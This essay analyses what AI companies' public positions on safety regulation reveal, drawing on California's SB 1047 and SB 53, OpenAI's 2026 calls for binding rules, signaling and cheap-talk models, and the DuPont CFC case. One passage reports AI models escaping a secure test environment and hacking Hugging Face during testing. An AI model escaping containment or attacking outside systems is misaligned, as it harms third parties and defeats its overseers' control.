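# Reading AI companies' public positions on safety regulation as evidence

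## What a company's position can be evidence of

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory national rules on AI safety. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the situation demanded more than voluntary commitments. Eighteen months earlier, in OpenAI's submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) had asked for a federal override that would free companies from state rules on the most advanced models if they voluntarily cooperated with Washington.

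AI companies take public positions on particular rules, and on regulation in general, in legislative testimony, answers to government consultations, open letters, blog posts and endorsements of bills. Lawmakers, journalists and investors read these positions for clues to what the company will do next and what the technology can do. Taking a position at face value seems naive because the company has a financial stake in the outcome, but the position is still informative because the company knows more about the technology than almost anyone else.

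A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A voluntary safety framework is a company's own published policy on how it will manage severe risks from its models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, and requires all frontier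 developers to report serious incidents to the state.

California's SB 1047 would have limited what a company could release. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but sets no particular standard for doing so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this "a very light-touch approach." A company could oppose SB 1047 and support SB 53 without changing its mind about anything, so the labels "for regulation" and "against regulation" are too coarse to be very useful.

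### Three things to learn from one statement

A reader may want to learn one of three things from a company's stated position. The first is how the company will act when a specific bill is close to passing, such as whether its lobbyists will support the bill, weaken it or try to defeat it. The second is how the company will develop and release its models, for instance whether it will delay a launch after a bad test result. The third is whether the danger is real, which depends on the technology and not on who is speaking.

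OpenAI's September 2026 post is evidence about all three, but its strength varies widely. On legislation, Lehane endorsed four named California bills, which is more than a general wish for rules. But all four had already passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor, so the endorsement came too late to show whether OpenAI would have fought them in committee. One of them, AB 1864, imposes duties on companies that synthesize genes. The post is vaguer about Congress. Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but named no bill, so the company can decide later which bills qualify.

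Lehane promised in a post that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI decides what is unacceptable, so the promise rules out little. The post also describes steps OpenAI had already taken, such as requiring its Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before wider use inside the company. These claims about past actions are better evidence of the company's conduct because an auditor or a former employee could contradict them.

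A company's request for safety rules is weak evidence of danger, since the company might ask for unrelated reasons. The events behind the request are stronger evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connected OpenAI's request to incidents in which models from several developers had reached outside systems during testing. In OpenAI's case, two models escaped a secure test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Because the incident affected a third party and embarrassed OpenAI, which disclosed it, even an observer who distrusts everything OpenAI's policy team says can learn from it.

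A company might also publish careful tests showing that its model can break into hospital networks while opposing every proposed safety bill. The public would learn a good deal about the danger from those tests, but would have no reason to find the company's lobbying encouraging.

Policy submissions are probably the wrong place to look for evidence of danger. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI proceedings and found that comments from businesses cited less evidence than comments of the same length from other groups. Citation counts miss technical knowledge that a company has never published, which may be the knowledge that matters most, but that knowledge would show up in test results and incident reports. California's SB 53 also now forbids frontier developers to make materially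 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for good faith, but it has no such ban on exaggerating their support for a bill.

### Why a company might ask for rules

A frontier developer may call for binding safety rules simply because its leaders are worried. Some evidence suggests that company statements can reflect leaders' convictions. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, collected 9,917 public stances that 836 large American firms took between 2008 and 2025 on issues such as climate change and abortion. Only 3% of the stances backed a policy by appeal to the company's own interests, and firms took more liberal stances as more Democrats joined their leadership. These findings apply only partly to AI, because those issues had at best a loose connection to what the firms sold, while safety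 rules directly affect a frontier developer's core business. Conway and colleagues also found that taking stances was only weakly related to lobbying, so a company's public statements may be a poor guide to how it lobbies.

A company can also gain from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. When OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to toughen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez asked Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, about the request. Kimura said the new duties could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. (AI Squared specializes in AI control systems, so Kimura may not be neutral either.) The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* similarly argued that well-resourced labs already do everything OpenAI listed in its September request, while a smaller company would have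 to build a department to catch up.

The strength of this argument depends on which companies the rule covers. Lehane asked for federal requirements that would apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to startups, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies above the $500 million threshold. Such rules would have little effect on a small startup, but they could still hurt a mid-sized company about to cross the threshold or a large competitor with weaker safety practices. Lawmakers can also lower the thresholds later.

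A company may also back a rule it does not want because something worse looks likely, which is called strategic accommodation. Broockman (2012) documents a clear case in *The "Problem of Preferences"*. American business groups and the American Medical Association had long fought Medicare, the public health insurance program for the elderly. After the Democratic landslide of 1964 made some version of it nearly certain, the medical association drafted a more limited plan and spent close to $1 million advertising it. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers declared that industry could strongly support a Republican alternative. Broockman concluded from recently opened archives, including President Johnson's telephone calls and the business lobbies' papers, that these groups had never wanted the program. Without that evidence, their statements look like business support for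 expanding the welfare state, and some scholars have interpreted late endorsements that way.

Scholars looking at the same kind of endorsement still disagree about how far this generalizes. Broockman reports the opposing view of Peter Swenson, who points to employers backing welfare programs in private as well as in public. Swenson argues that large firms already paying for pensions wanted the state to take over that expense so they could compete with smaller firms that paid nothing.

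The last motive on the list is reputation. A frontier developer has to recruit researchers, reassure customers, attract investors and stay on good terms with officials, and calling for safety rules may help with any of these. OpenAI made its August request a month after the Hugging Face hack, when looking responsible had obvious value. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) offers a rough measure of how the audience might affect what an organization says. It compares what 348 respondents to the European Commission's consultation on AI rules wrote in public submissions with how they answered a questionnaire. Business associations stressed AI concerns more in their submissions than in their answers, by about one standard deviation, while public authorities leaned the other way. But a language model scored the submissions, and its scores barely correlated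 with the questionnaire, so part of the gap may come from comparing two unlike measures. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the gap as proof of strategy, which seems right.

An executive can have several of these motives at once. The same person can worry about AI-designed pathogens, notice that the proposed rule would slow a rival, prefer it to a harsher bill in the next state, and enjoy the favorable press. After making the case for the moat, Kimura added that the safeguards might also be necessary: "Both of those statements can exist at the same time." The same caution applies to charges of regulatory capture, which means that regulation has been bent to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Tran and colleagues cite the scholar Daniel Carpenter for the point that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Finding that a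 company would profit from a rule does not show whether the company is sincere or whether the rule is good.

### Why a company might oppose them

Companies also have mixed motives for opposing regulation, so their opposition deserves the same scrutiny as their support. Opposition can seem more honest because it fits what people expect a company to want.

Some objections to safety regulation are sincere. In the 2025 submission, Lehane argued that 781 proposed state bills threatened to create a patchwork of rules that would slow innovation, and that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Someone could believe all of that and also fear AI catastrophe. Newsom, who wasn't selling an AI model, vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. In the same message,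 he called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He is an imperfect example, though, because he governed the state where much of the industry is based.

The commercial motive is just as easy to find. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) noted that preemption could instantly wipe out the pending state bills. The audience matters too, because OpenAI was answering an administration that had made American dominance in AI its stated policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how directly companies tied their requests for regulatory relief to rivalry with China. Some opponents argue on behalf of third parties. In 2025 OpenAI warned Newsom about compliance costs, saying "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This is the moat argument that Kimura applied to OpenAI a year later.

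Opposition can also be a bargaining position. Broockman lists withholding support to win concessions among the common reasons for misstating a preference. A group that would accept a bill as it stands may still resist it, because supporting it would win no concessions. For example, several trade associations registered as opposed to SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, so they may have been willing to accept a later version. According to the Assembly committee, the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

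### How far a statement should move an observer

Nobody outside the company can see which motives are at work. An observer can still ask how much more probable the statement is if some hypothesis is true than if it is false. That number is the likelihood ratio, and it says how far to update:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company will back a binding bill when its support matters. Out of 100 such companies, 30 will back the bill and 70 will not. Suppose also that 90% of the willing companies and 60% of the unwilling ones make a general call for regulation. Then 27 willing companies and 42 unwilling ones make the call, so a company that makes it has a 27 in 69 chance of being willing. The call raises the observer's estimate only modestly, from 30% to 39%.

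Now suppose the company endorses a named bill instead, and that 60% of the willing companies would do this but only 10% of the unwilling, who would rather avoid committing themselves. That leaves 18 willing endorsers and 7 unwilling ones, so the probability rises to 72%. The endorsement is much better evidence than a general call, even though fewer willing companies make it, because unwilling companies so rarely do.

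| Invented case, starting from 30% | If it will back the bill | If it will not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a general call for regulation | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Endorses a named bill | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| Does not endorse the named bill | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 16% |
| Endorses a bill already sure to pass | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |

The bottom row shows the same problem as the Medicare case. When a bill looks certain to pass, even companies that don't want it have reasons to endorse it, so a named endorsement may be no better evidence than a general call for regulation. Broockman therefore advises comparing what the same group says at different times and to different audiences, and watching whether its position changes with its political prospects. A later article, *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, repeats this advice.

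The ratio also depends on the question the observer is asking. An observer might instead use the endorsement that moved the probability of backing a bill to 72% to judge whether the danger is real, again starting from an invented 30%. If rivalry and reputation would lead companies to endorse the bill 25% of the time when there is no real danger and 30% of the time when there is, the endorsement raises the probability of real danger only to 34%.

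The same arithmetic applies when an observer discovers a selfish motive behind a company's statement. If the company would have made the statement whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the observer goes back to 30% but has no reason to go lower. People who dismiss a risk because a company profits from talking about it tend to treat an uninformative statement as evidence of safety.

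In practice the percentages are guesses, and the hardest to guess is how often an unwilling company would say the same thing. Formal models of signaling are attempts to derive that frequency from the speaker's incentives. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the ratios for the general call and the named endorsement would give 79%, but if every company that endorses a bill also makes the general call, the call adds no information and the estimate stays at 72%. Speeches, posts and interviews from one policy team are usually worth little more as evidence than the most specific one.

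## When an interested party's statement carries information

How often an unwilling company would make the same statement as a willing one depends on what each gives up by making it and what each gains if people believe it. Economists and political scientists have worked this out for several simple situations in which a speaker knows something a listener needs to know, the two want different things, and the listener is aware of this. The models assume that both sides reason about each other better than most legislatures do, but they still give usable predictions about which corporate statements deserve attention.

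### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. A blog post calling for "sensible regulation" is close to pure cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such talk can convey information even when the speaker has a stake in the outcome, but only coarsely. In effect, the speaker reports which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in.

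Suppose a company knows how safe its technology is, on a scale from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (harmless). The legislature does not know and considers every point on the scale equally likely. It must choose how much freedom to give the company, also from 0 to 1, and wants freedom to match safety. The company wants slightly more freedom than that, by an amount *b* that both sides know. If *b* = 0.1, a company whose technology is at 0.5 wants freedom of 0.6. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom granted and the freedom it wanted.

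Exact reports cannot be credible here. If the legislature believed them, the company at 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the outcome it wanted. If the legislature expected this and subtracted 0.1, the company would add another 0.1, and so on until the reports carried no information.

A vague report can survive. Let the company say only "dangerous" or "fairly safe", and let the legislature take these to mean below or above some cutoff *t*. The legislature then does best by choosing the middle of the range, which is *t*/2 after "dangerous" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "fairly safe". For companies on both sides of the cutoff to tell the truth, a company exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two responses, so its ideal point *t* + *b* must lie halfway between them:

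*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. Saying "dangerous" leads to freedom of 0.15, and saying "fairly safe" leads to 0.65. A company at 0.2 wants freedom of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits the danger. It would prefer to overstate its safety a little, but the only overstatement available is a large one that would give it more freedom than it wants.

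*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives the rule for more than two messages: each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Three ranges therefore need lengths of *x*, *x* + 4*b* and *x* + 8*b* that add up to 1, which is possible only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083. When *b* is 0.1, at most two messages can be credible. When *b* reaches 0.25, the lower of the two ranges has zero length, so the statement carries no information.

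| Gap between company and legislature (*b*) | Credible messages | Where the scale divides | Cut in the legislature's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | nowhere | 0% |

The last column is a reason not to dismiss cheap talk altogether. At *b* = 0.1, a single vague word removes most of the legislature's error. "Dangerous" is more informative than "fairly safe", narrowing the truth to 30% of the scale rather than 70%, because a company that wants more freedom has a reason to say "fairly safe" in so many cases.

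For corporate advocacy, the model predicts that general expressions of support or concern will be common and slightly informative, while exact figures that nobody can check will be no more informative than vague claims. If a company announces that a bill would delay its research by 14 months, a listener should probably hear "this bill would slow us down". Endorsing a named bill is precise in a different way, because it ties the company to a text. The company may face consequences if it later fights that text, so the endorsement is no longer pure cheap talk.

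These are best cases. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, even if their interests coincide. (The theorem about ranges holds up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof and corrected them.)

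Sobel also identifies when cheap talk cannot convey information. If every type of speaker wants the same response, every type will say whatever produces it. Job applicants all want the higher wage, so an employer learns nothing from a bare claim to be talented. Likewise, if a company wants as much freedom as possible however dangerous its technology is, the public can't learn how dangerous the technology is from what the company says. Customers also learn nothing from a company's claim to take safety seriously, since careful and careless companies both want customers to believe it. The value of AI companies' statements as evidence therefore depends largely on whether the companies want only somewhat lighter rules than the public would choose, or the lightest rules they can get. The answer could differ between companies, and it could change for one company as competition increases.

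Comparisons can be credible even when absolute claims are not. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer would ignore a claim that both are excellent, but the seller doesn't care which one sells, so has no reason to lie about which is better. In the worked example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company's view that engineered pathogens are a more pressing danger than election interference may be better evidence than its view of how large either danger is, but only if the company has no stake in the ranking. A developer whose models are unusually good at biology would have a stake, and Wolitzky notes that even small private preferences of this sort might invalidate the result.

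### Claims that someone can check

A company can sometimes prove what it says. Sobel describes what should then happen if companies can't lie and everyone agrees on what counts as good news. The company with the best test results publishes them. Listeners now expect less of the companies that stayed silent, which gives the next best a reason to publish too. This continues until only the company with the worst results has nothing to gain by publishing, so listeners take silence as a sign of bad results.

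This argument fits AI companies poorly because their audiences disagree about which results are good news. A test showing that a model can find flaws in banking software may impress investors and alarm regulators, so a company could hide or publish the same result depending on whose opinion matters more at the time. The argument also requires listeners to know that the results exist, since a legislature that has never heard of a test cannot draw conclusions from a company's silence about it.

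A company's situation usually falls between proof and cheap talk: it could mislead people but would find it awkward. Its engineers know the internal risk estimates, and some of them may object, resign or talk to a reporter. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models speakers who face a penalty for departing from a private reference point, such as an internal score or an accounting estimate. Without the penalty, the model reduces to cheap talk, but even a small penalty allows equilibria in which the listener learns nearly the whole truth.

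Speakers in these equilibria still exaggerate heavily. Listeners can work back to the truth because the exaggeration varies with the facts in a way they understand. A senator reading a company's testimony would have to know roughly how much that company exaggerates, which takes experience with its past testimony. The company's internal score could also be wrong, in which case a company that sticks closely to it will repeat the error.

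### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for a company that did not mean what it says. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such a signal works, using an example about education. Some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to workers whose education level is at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

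A less productive worker will skip the education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so *y*\* has to be above 1. A more productive worker will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, so *y*\* has to be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though the education in this example makes nobody more productive. The sorting depends on education costing less productive workers more. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

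For a company that wants people to believe it cares about safety, the condition is:

cost of the act if sincere < gain from being believed < cost of the act if insincere

Suppose a reputation for caring about safety is worth $100 million to any developer, and a bill would force developers to withhold models that fail an outside test. A developer that would withhold them anyway would spend $30 million on auditors and paperwork, while one that would otherwise release them would lose $300 million in sales. If any developer that backed the bill were then bound by it, only the first developer would back it.

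But an endorsement can only change a bill's chance of passing. If the insincere developer's support raises that chance by one percentage point, the expected cost is $3 million, and it will endorse the bill to win $100 million of goodwill. If its support raises the chance by 50 points, the expected cost is $150 million, and it will keep quiet. Endorsing a bill that is sure to fail or sure to pass costs almost nothing, so an endorsement is a strong signal only when the outcome is in doubt and the company has substantial influence over it.

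Expensive acts can also fail the condition. A $20 million advertising campaign about responsible AI costs a sincere company the same as an insincere one. Sobel notes that burning money can be informative in some models of advertising, but in those models the better firm must gain more from being believed, perhaps because it expects its reputation to survive later scrutiny. A grant to university safety researchers has the same problem as the campaign, although it may do more good.

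Acts that restrict a company's own later choices look more promising as evidence. A developer could give an outside body the power to block a release, or accept legal liability for harms it says it can prevent. A company that expects to behave well should have less to lose from either commitment. Holding back a finished model after a bad test result could also be informative, since a company unconcerned about the danger would not give up the revenue. But an observer would want to know whether the model was really finished and whether the company had enough computing power to serve it.

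Spence remarks in a footnote that the cost of a signal can depend on one kind of ability and not another. This matters for safety rules because a company that already runs the tests a bill would require can comply at little extra cost, whether its leaders are frightened of AI or merely well organized. Its endorsement is therefore good evidence that it can comply, but not that the danger is real.

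The absence of a costly signal can also mean very little. If withholding a model would cost even the sincere company $150 million, and the gain in reputation is worth only $100 million, neither company will withhold it for that reason. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspect that most information is shared in ways other than costly signals, so an observer who waits for such signals may have little evidence. One of those other ways is reputation. Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but the few companies at the frontier of AI testify repeatedly to the same officials, so a misleading statement can hurt them later if someone keeps track.

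### Advice against the adviser's interest

When listeners know an adviser's bias, they can learn a great deal from the rare occasions when the adviser recommends against it. The political scientist Randall Calvert modeled this in 1985 and found that a rational decision maker may have good reason to prefer biased advice, even if it is no easier to get than neutral advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a harmful policy in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

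Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety rule is worthwhile and will vote for it only if that rises to 70%. A neutral expert gives the right advice 80% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the rule is worthwhile in 300. The expert recommends it in 240 of those and in 140 of the other 700, so a recommendation raises the senator's estimate to 240 in 380, or 63%. That is still below 70%, so the senator votes no whatever the expert says.

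Now the senator asks a company that dislikes regulation. The company recommends the rule in only 120 of the 300 situations where the rule is worthwhile, and in 35 of the 700 where it isn't. When the rule is worthwhile, the company gives bad advice far more often than the expert does. But if the company recommends the rule, the senator's estimate of the chance that the rule is worthwhile rises from 30% to 77% (120 in 155), and the senator votes yes. If the company opposes the rule, as it usually does, the estimate falls only to 21%.

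All of this depends on the senator being right about what the company wants. Suppose the rule would also hamper a competitor, so the company recommends it in 245 of the 700 situations where it is not worthwhile. The probability that the rule is worthwhile, given the recommendation, is then 120 in 365, or 33%, barely changed from where it started. A senator who has not noticed the competitor will still treat the recommendation as an admission against interest and move to 77%. Opponents of regulation could make the reverse mistake. They might assume that a company expects to profit from a rule when it actually expects to lose, and so ignore a warning they should heed.

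It is easy to mistake an AI company's support for regulation for a statement against its own interest, because "regulation" suggests a burden and the listener may not have checked who bears it. A company also has more than one interest. The chief executive may want goodwill in Washington, the sales team may want an early release, and the legal department may want one federal rule instead of fifty state ones. A position that runs against one of these interests may serve another.

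### Why firms ask for rules

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation rather than having it forced on them. He concluded that regulation of an industry is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The benefits he listed included subsidies, limits on new competitors, and control over substitute products. He tested this partly with the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railroads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

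Dickinson applies the argument to technology and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. A few large companies have much to gain from doing so, while the public's losses are spread too thinly for anyone to organize against it. Dickinson argues for leaving AI mostly to general law, and the theory suits that conclusion. But Stigler himself allowed that some regulation is plainly onerous to the industry it covers. The theory is a reason to ask who gains from a particular rule, but the answer can't be known in advance from the theory alone.

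In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described how self-interested and sincere supporters end up backing the same regulation. Baptists back laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers back them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law. The bootleggers want to keep it because they profit from it, so their support isn't evidence about whether drinking is harmful.

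Yandle's story is a reason to look closely at the details of a rule. Baptists and bootleggers both want the liquor stores closed on Sundays, but only the Baptists would also want the police to chase bootleggers that day. Similarly, an AI developer that wants protection from dangerous models and one that wants protection from competitors might both support a licensing law, but they would probably disagree about how hard it should be for a small, careful newcomer to get a license.

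Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) formalized the competitive motive in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. When rivals' costs go up, they produce less or charge more, so the company can raise its own price without having to drive them out of business. The company gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost.

Take a rule that requires every developer, large or small, to spend $10 million a year on auditors, in an invented market where each customer brings in $5 of profit:

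| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 20 million | 1 million |
| Profit before the rule | $100 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the rule per customer | $0.50 | $10 |
| Profit after the rule, if no customers move | $90 million | −$5 million |

The rule costs the small developer 20 times as much per customer and puts it out of business. The large developer has not gained yet, though the usual argument about moats stops here. Even if it picks up all of the small developer's customers, it takes in $105 million and pays $10 million for auditors, leaving $95 million, which is less than it earned before. To come out ahead, it must also raise its price by about 24 cents per customer without losing any customers, or the rule must drive out more competitors. If four small developers closed instead of one, its profit would reach $110 million at the old price.

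A rule can be unfair to small firms without giving a large one a reason to lobby for it. If a small developer can afford a fixed cost, it may not change its prices, and then the large developer gains nothing from that cost. But a cost that grows with each customer would push the small developer's price up even if that developer stayed in business.

The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that firms that can meet a rule cheaply will favor it and firms that cannot will fight it. The theory does not explain why a company would back a rule likely to cost it more than its competitors, so that company's support is better evidence of conviction, or else of fear that something worse is coming.

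### Support that arrives late

A company's position on a bill reflects how it ranks the outcomes it considers possible, which may no longer include its favorite. Suppose a company values no law at 10, a weak law at 6 and a strict law at 0. If it backs the weak law, it gets the weak law. If it fights every bill, it gets either no law or the strict one. When the chance of a strict law is only 10%, fighting is worth 9 on average, so the company fights. When an election raises that chance to 70%, fighting is worth only 3, so the company backs the weak law and says it has always believed in balanced legislation. Its position changes as the chance passes 40%, even though it values the three outcomes the same as before.

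A match between a law and what some businesses said at the time does not show that those businesses got what they wanted. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson (2002) make this case about the Social Security Act of 1935 in *Business Power and Social Policy*. Several prominent executives had supported public pensions, which some historians took as a sign that business had wanted the law and helped bring it about. Hacker and Pierson argue that the Depression had badly weakened business's influence over policy, so executives were choosing among options they would not have proposed themselves.

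In the Medicare case that Broockman studied, the public record alone looks suspicious. In 1961 the American Medical Association was distributing a recording in which Ronald Reagan warned that government health insurance for the elderly would lead to socialism. By early 1965 it was advertising its own limited plan. Congress had changed much more in those four years than the health of the elderly had. The timing suggests that the association was responding to Congress, and the archives confirm it.

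The late support from doctors and business groups still affected the bill. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee responsible for it, combined parts of the rival plans with the administration's own, and the resulting bill covered more than the administration had asked for. Insincere support can strengthen a law, so a lawmaker may welcome an endorsement that a scholar would discount as evidence of the endorser's views.

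A company that changes its position when the politics change may still be sincere. A serious accident, for example, can make a law more likely and also give the company a good reason to want one. Broockman had archives to help separate sincere support from accommodation. For a current bill, an observer can only check whether the company changed its position before or after the bill had enough votes, and whether it kept asking for weaker terms. Observers who always read early support as a plot against rivals and late support as accommodation leave companies no way to show that they are sincere.

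### What to look for in a statement

Five features of a company's statement bear on how much it reveals, and outsiders can observe all of them at least in part.

| Feature | A statement reveals more when | It reveals less when |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | it ties the company to a named bill or clause | it fits almost any law |
| Cost | a company that did not mean it would lose more than it gained | sincere and insincere companies pay the same |
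| Timing | the outcome is still in doubt | the law is certain to pass or certain to fail |
| Audience | listeners who want different things hear it together | each group of listeners hears its own version |
| Effect on rivals | the burden falls mainly on the speaker | the burden falls mainly on competitors |

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a company can sometimes make a credible statement in public when neither audience would have believed it in private. A developer would like a regulator to think that a rule is ruinously expensive and investors to think that it is trivial. In private, it can tell each of them what suits it. In public, exaggerating the cost to sway the regulator would also alarm investors. An observer can apply some of the same check by comparing a company's testimony with its securities filings, since a company can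 be sued for misleading investors there.

A bad score on one feature can cancel good scores on others. A company might endorse a named bill that would cost it a great deal, but if it does so the day after the final vote, the endorsement loses nearly all its value as evidence. A vague remark made early, to an audience that did not want to hear it, could be stronger evidence.

The effect on rivals is probably the hardest to judge from outside, because it depends on each company's compliance costs, which companies keep private. Reactions to amendments can help. If lawmakers propose exempting small developers, a company that mainly wanted to burden them loses its reason to support the bill, while a company worried about the largest models loses very little. But a company that believes small developers can build dangerous systems would also object to the exemption, so an observer has to check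 whether it expressed that worry before the amendment was proposed.

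## DuPont and the ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are nonflammable, nontoxic gases. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. DuPont, an American chemical company, sold them under the name Freon. By the mid-1970s it had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's regulatory strategy.

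In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom could destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed that they were harmful. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. The wording of the promise, the evidence and the company's conduct are all well documented, so the case is a good test of how much an observer can learn from a conditional pledge.

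### The pledge and its terms

DuPont made the promise in newspaper advertisements and to Congress, and *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy* (Smith, 1998) quotes both versions. In the advertisement, the chairman said DuPont was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. The testimony was firmer, stating that DuPont "will stop production" if "credible scientific data" showed that any CFC threatened health. In neither version did DuPont explain what would make evidence reputable or credible, who would decide, or how quickly production would end.

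DuPont's other statements suggested that it would demand strong evidence. One of its vice presidents told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative" (Multinational Monitor, 1990). Greenpeace, which campaigned against CFCs, quotes DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in a trade magazine in July 1975.

DuPont helped pay for research that could have proved it wrong. It had called other manufacturers together in 1972, before Molina and Rowland published, and the resulting program eventually gave outside scientists at least $20 million, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). While the research went on, DuPont asked lawmakers to hold off on regulation for two or three years. A company could have done this whether it meant to keep its promise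 or only wanted to delay regulation.

Consumers turned against CFC sprays anyway, the United States banned most of them in 1978, and DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols, so DuPont came to strongly dislike rules that applied only to American companies.

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed regulating other uses of CFCs too. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The same year, it broke with the rest of the chemical industry to support a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. DuPont's general attitude to environmental law was a poor guide to what it would accept for its own product.

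### From opposition to a phase-out

The pressure eased in the early 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1983 it had cut the estimate to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, which no model had predicted. Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence in June 1986. They found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont's internal assessment recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

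DuPont announced in a statement on 26 September 1986 that it now supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. But it still saw no immediate hazard at current levels, citing measurements that showed no persistent change in global ozone over the previous 20 years.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels from 1990 and required cuts reaching 50% by 1999. On the day of its adoption, a DuPont spokeswoman said the cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment" (Los Angeles Times, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*). A research plane flying through the Antarctic ozone hole the same day measured chlorine monoxide at about 500 times its normal level where ozone fell sharply (C&EN, 1988).

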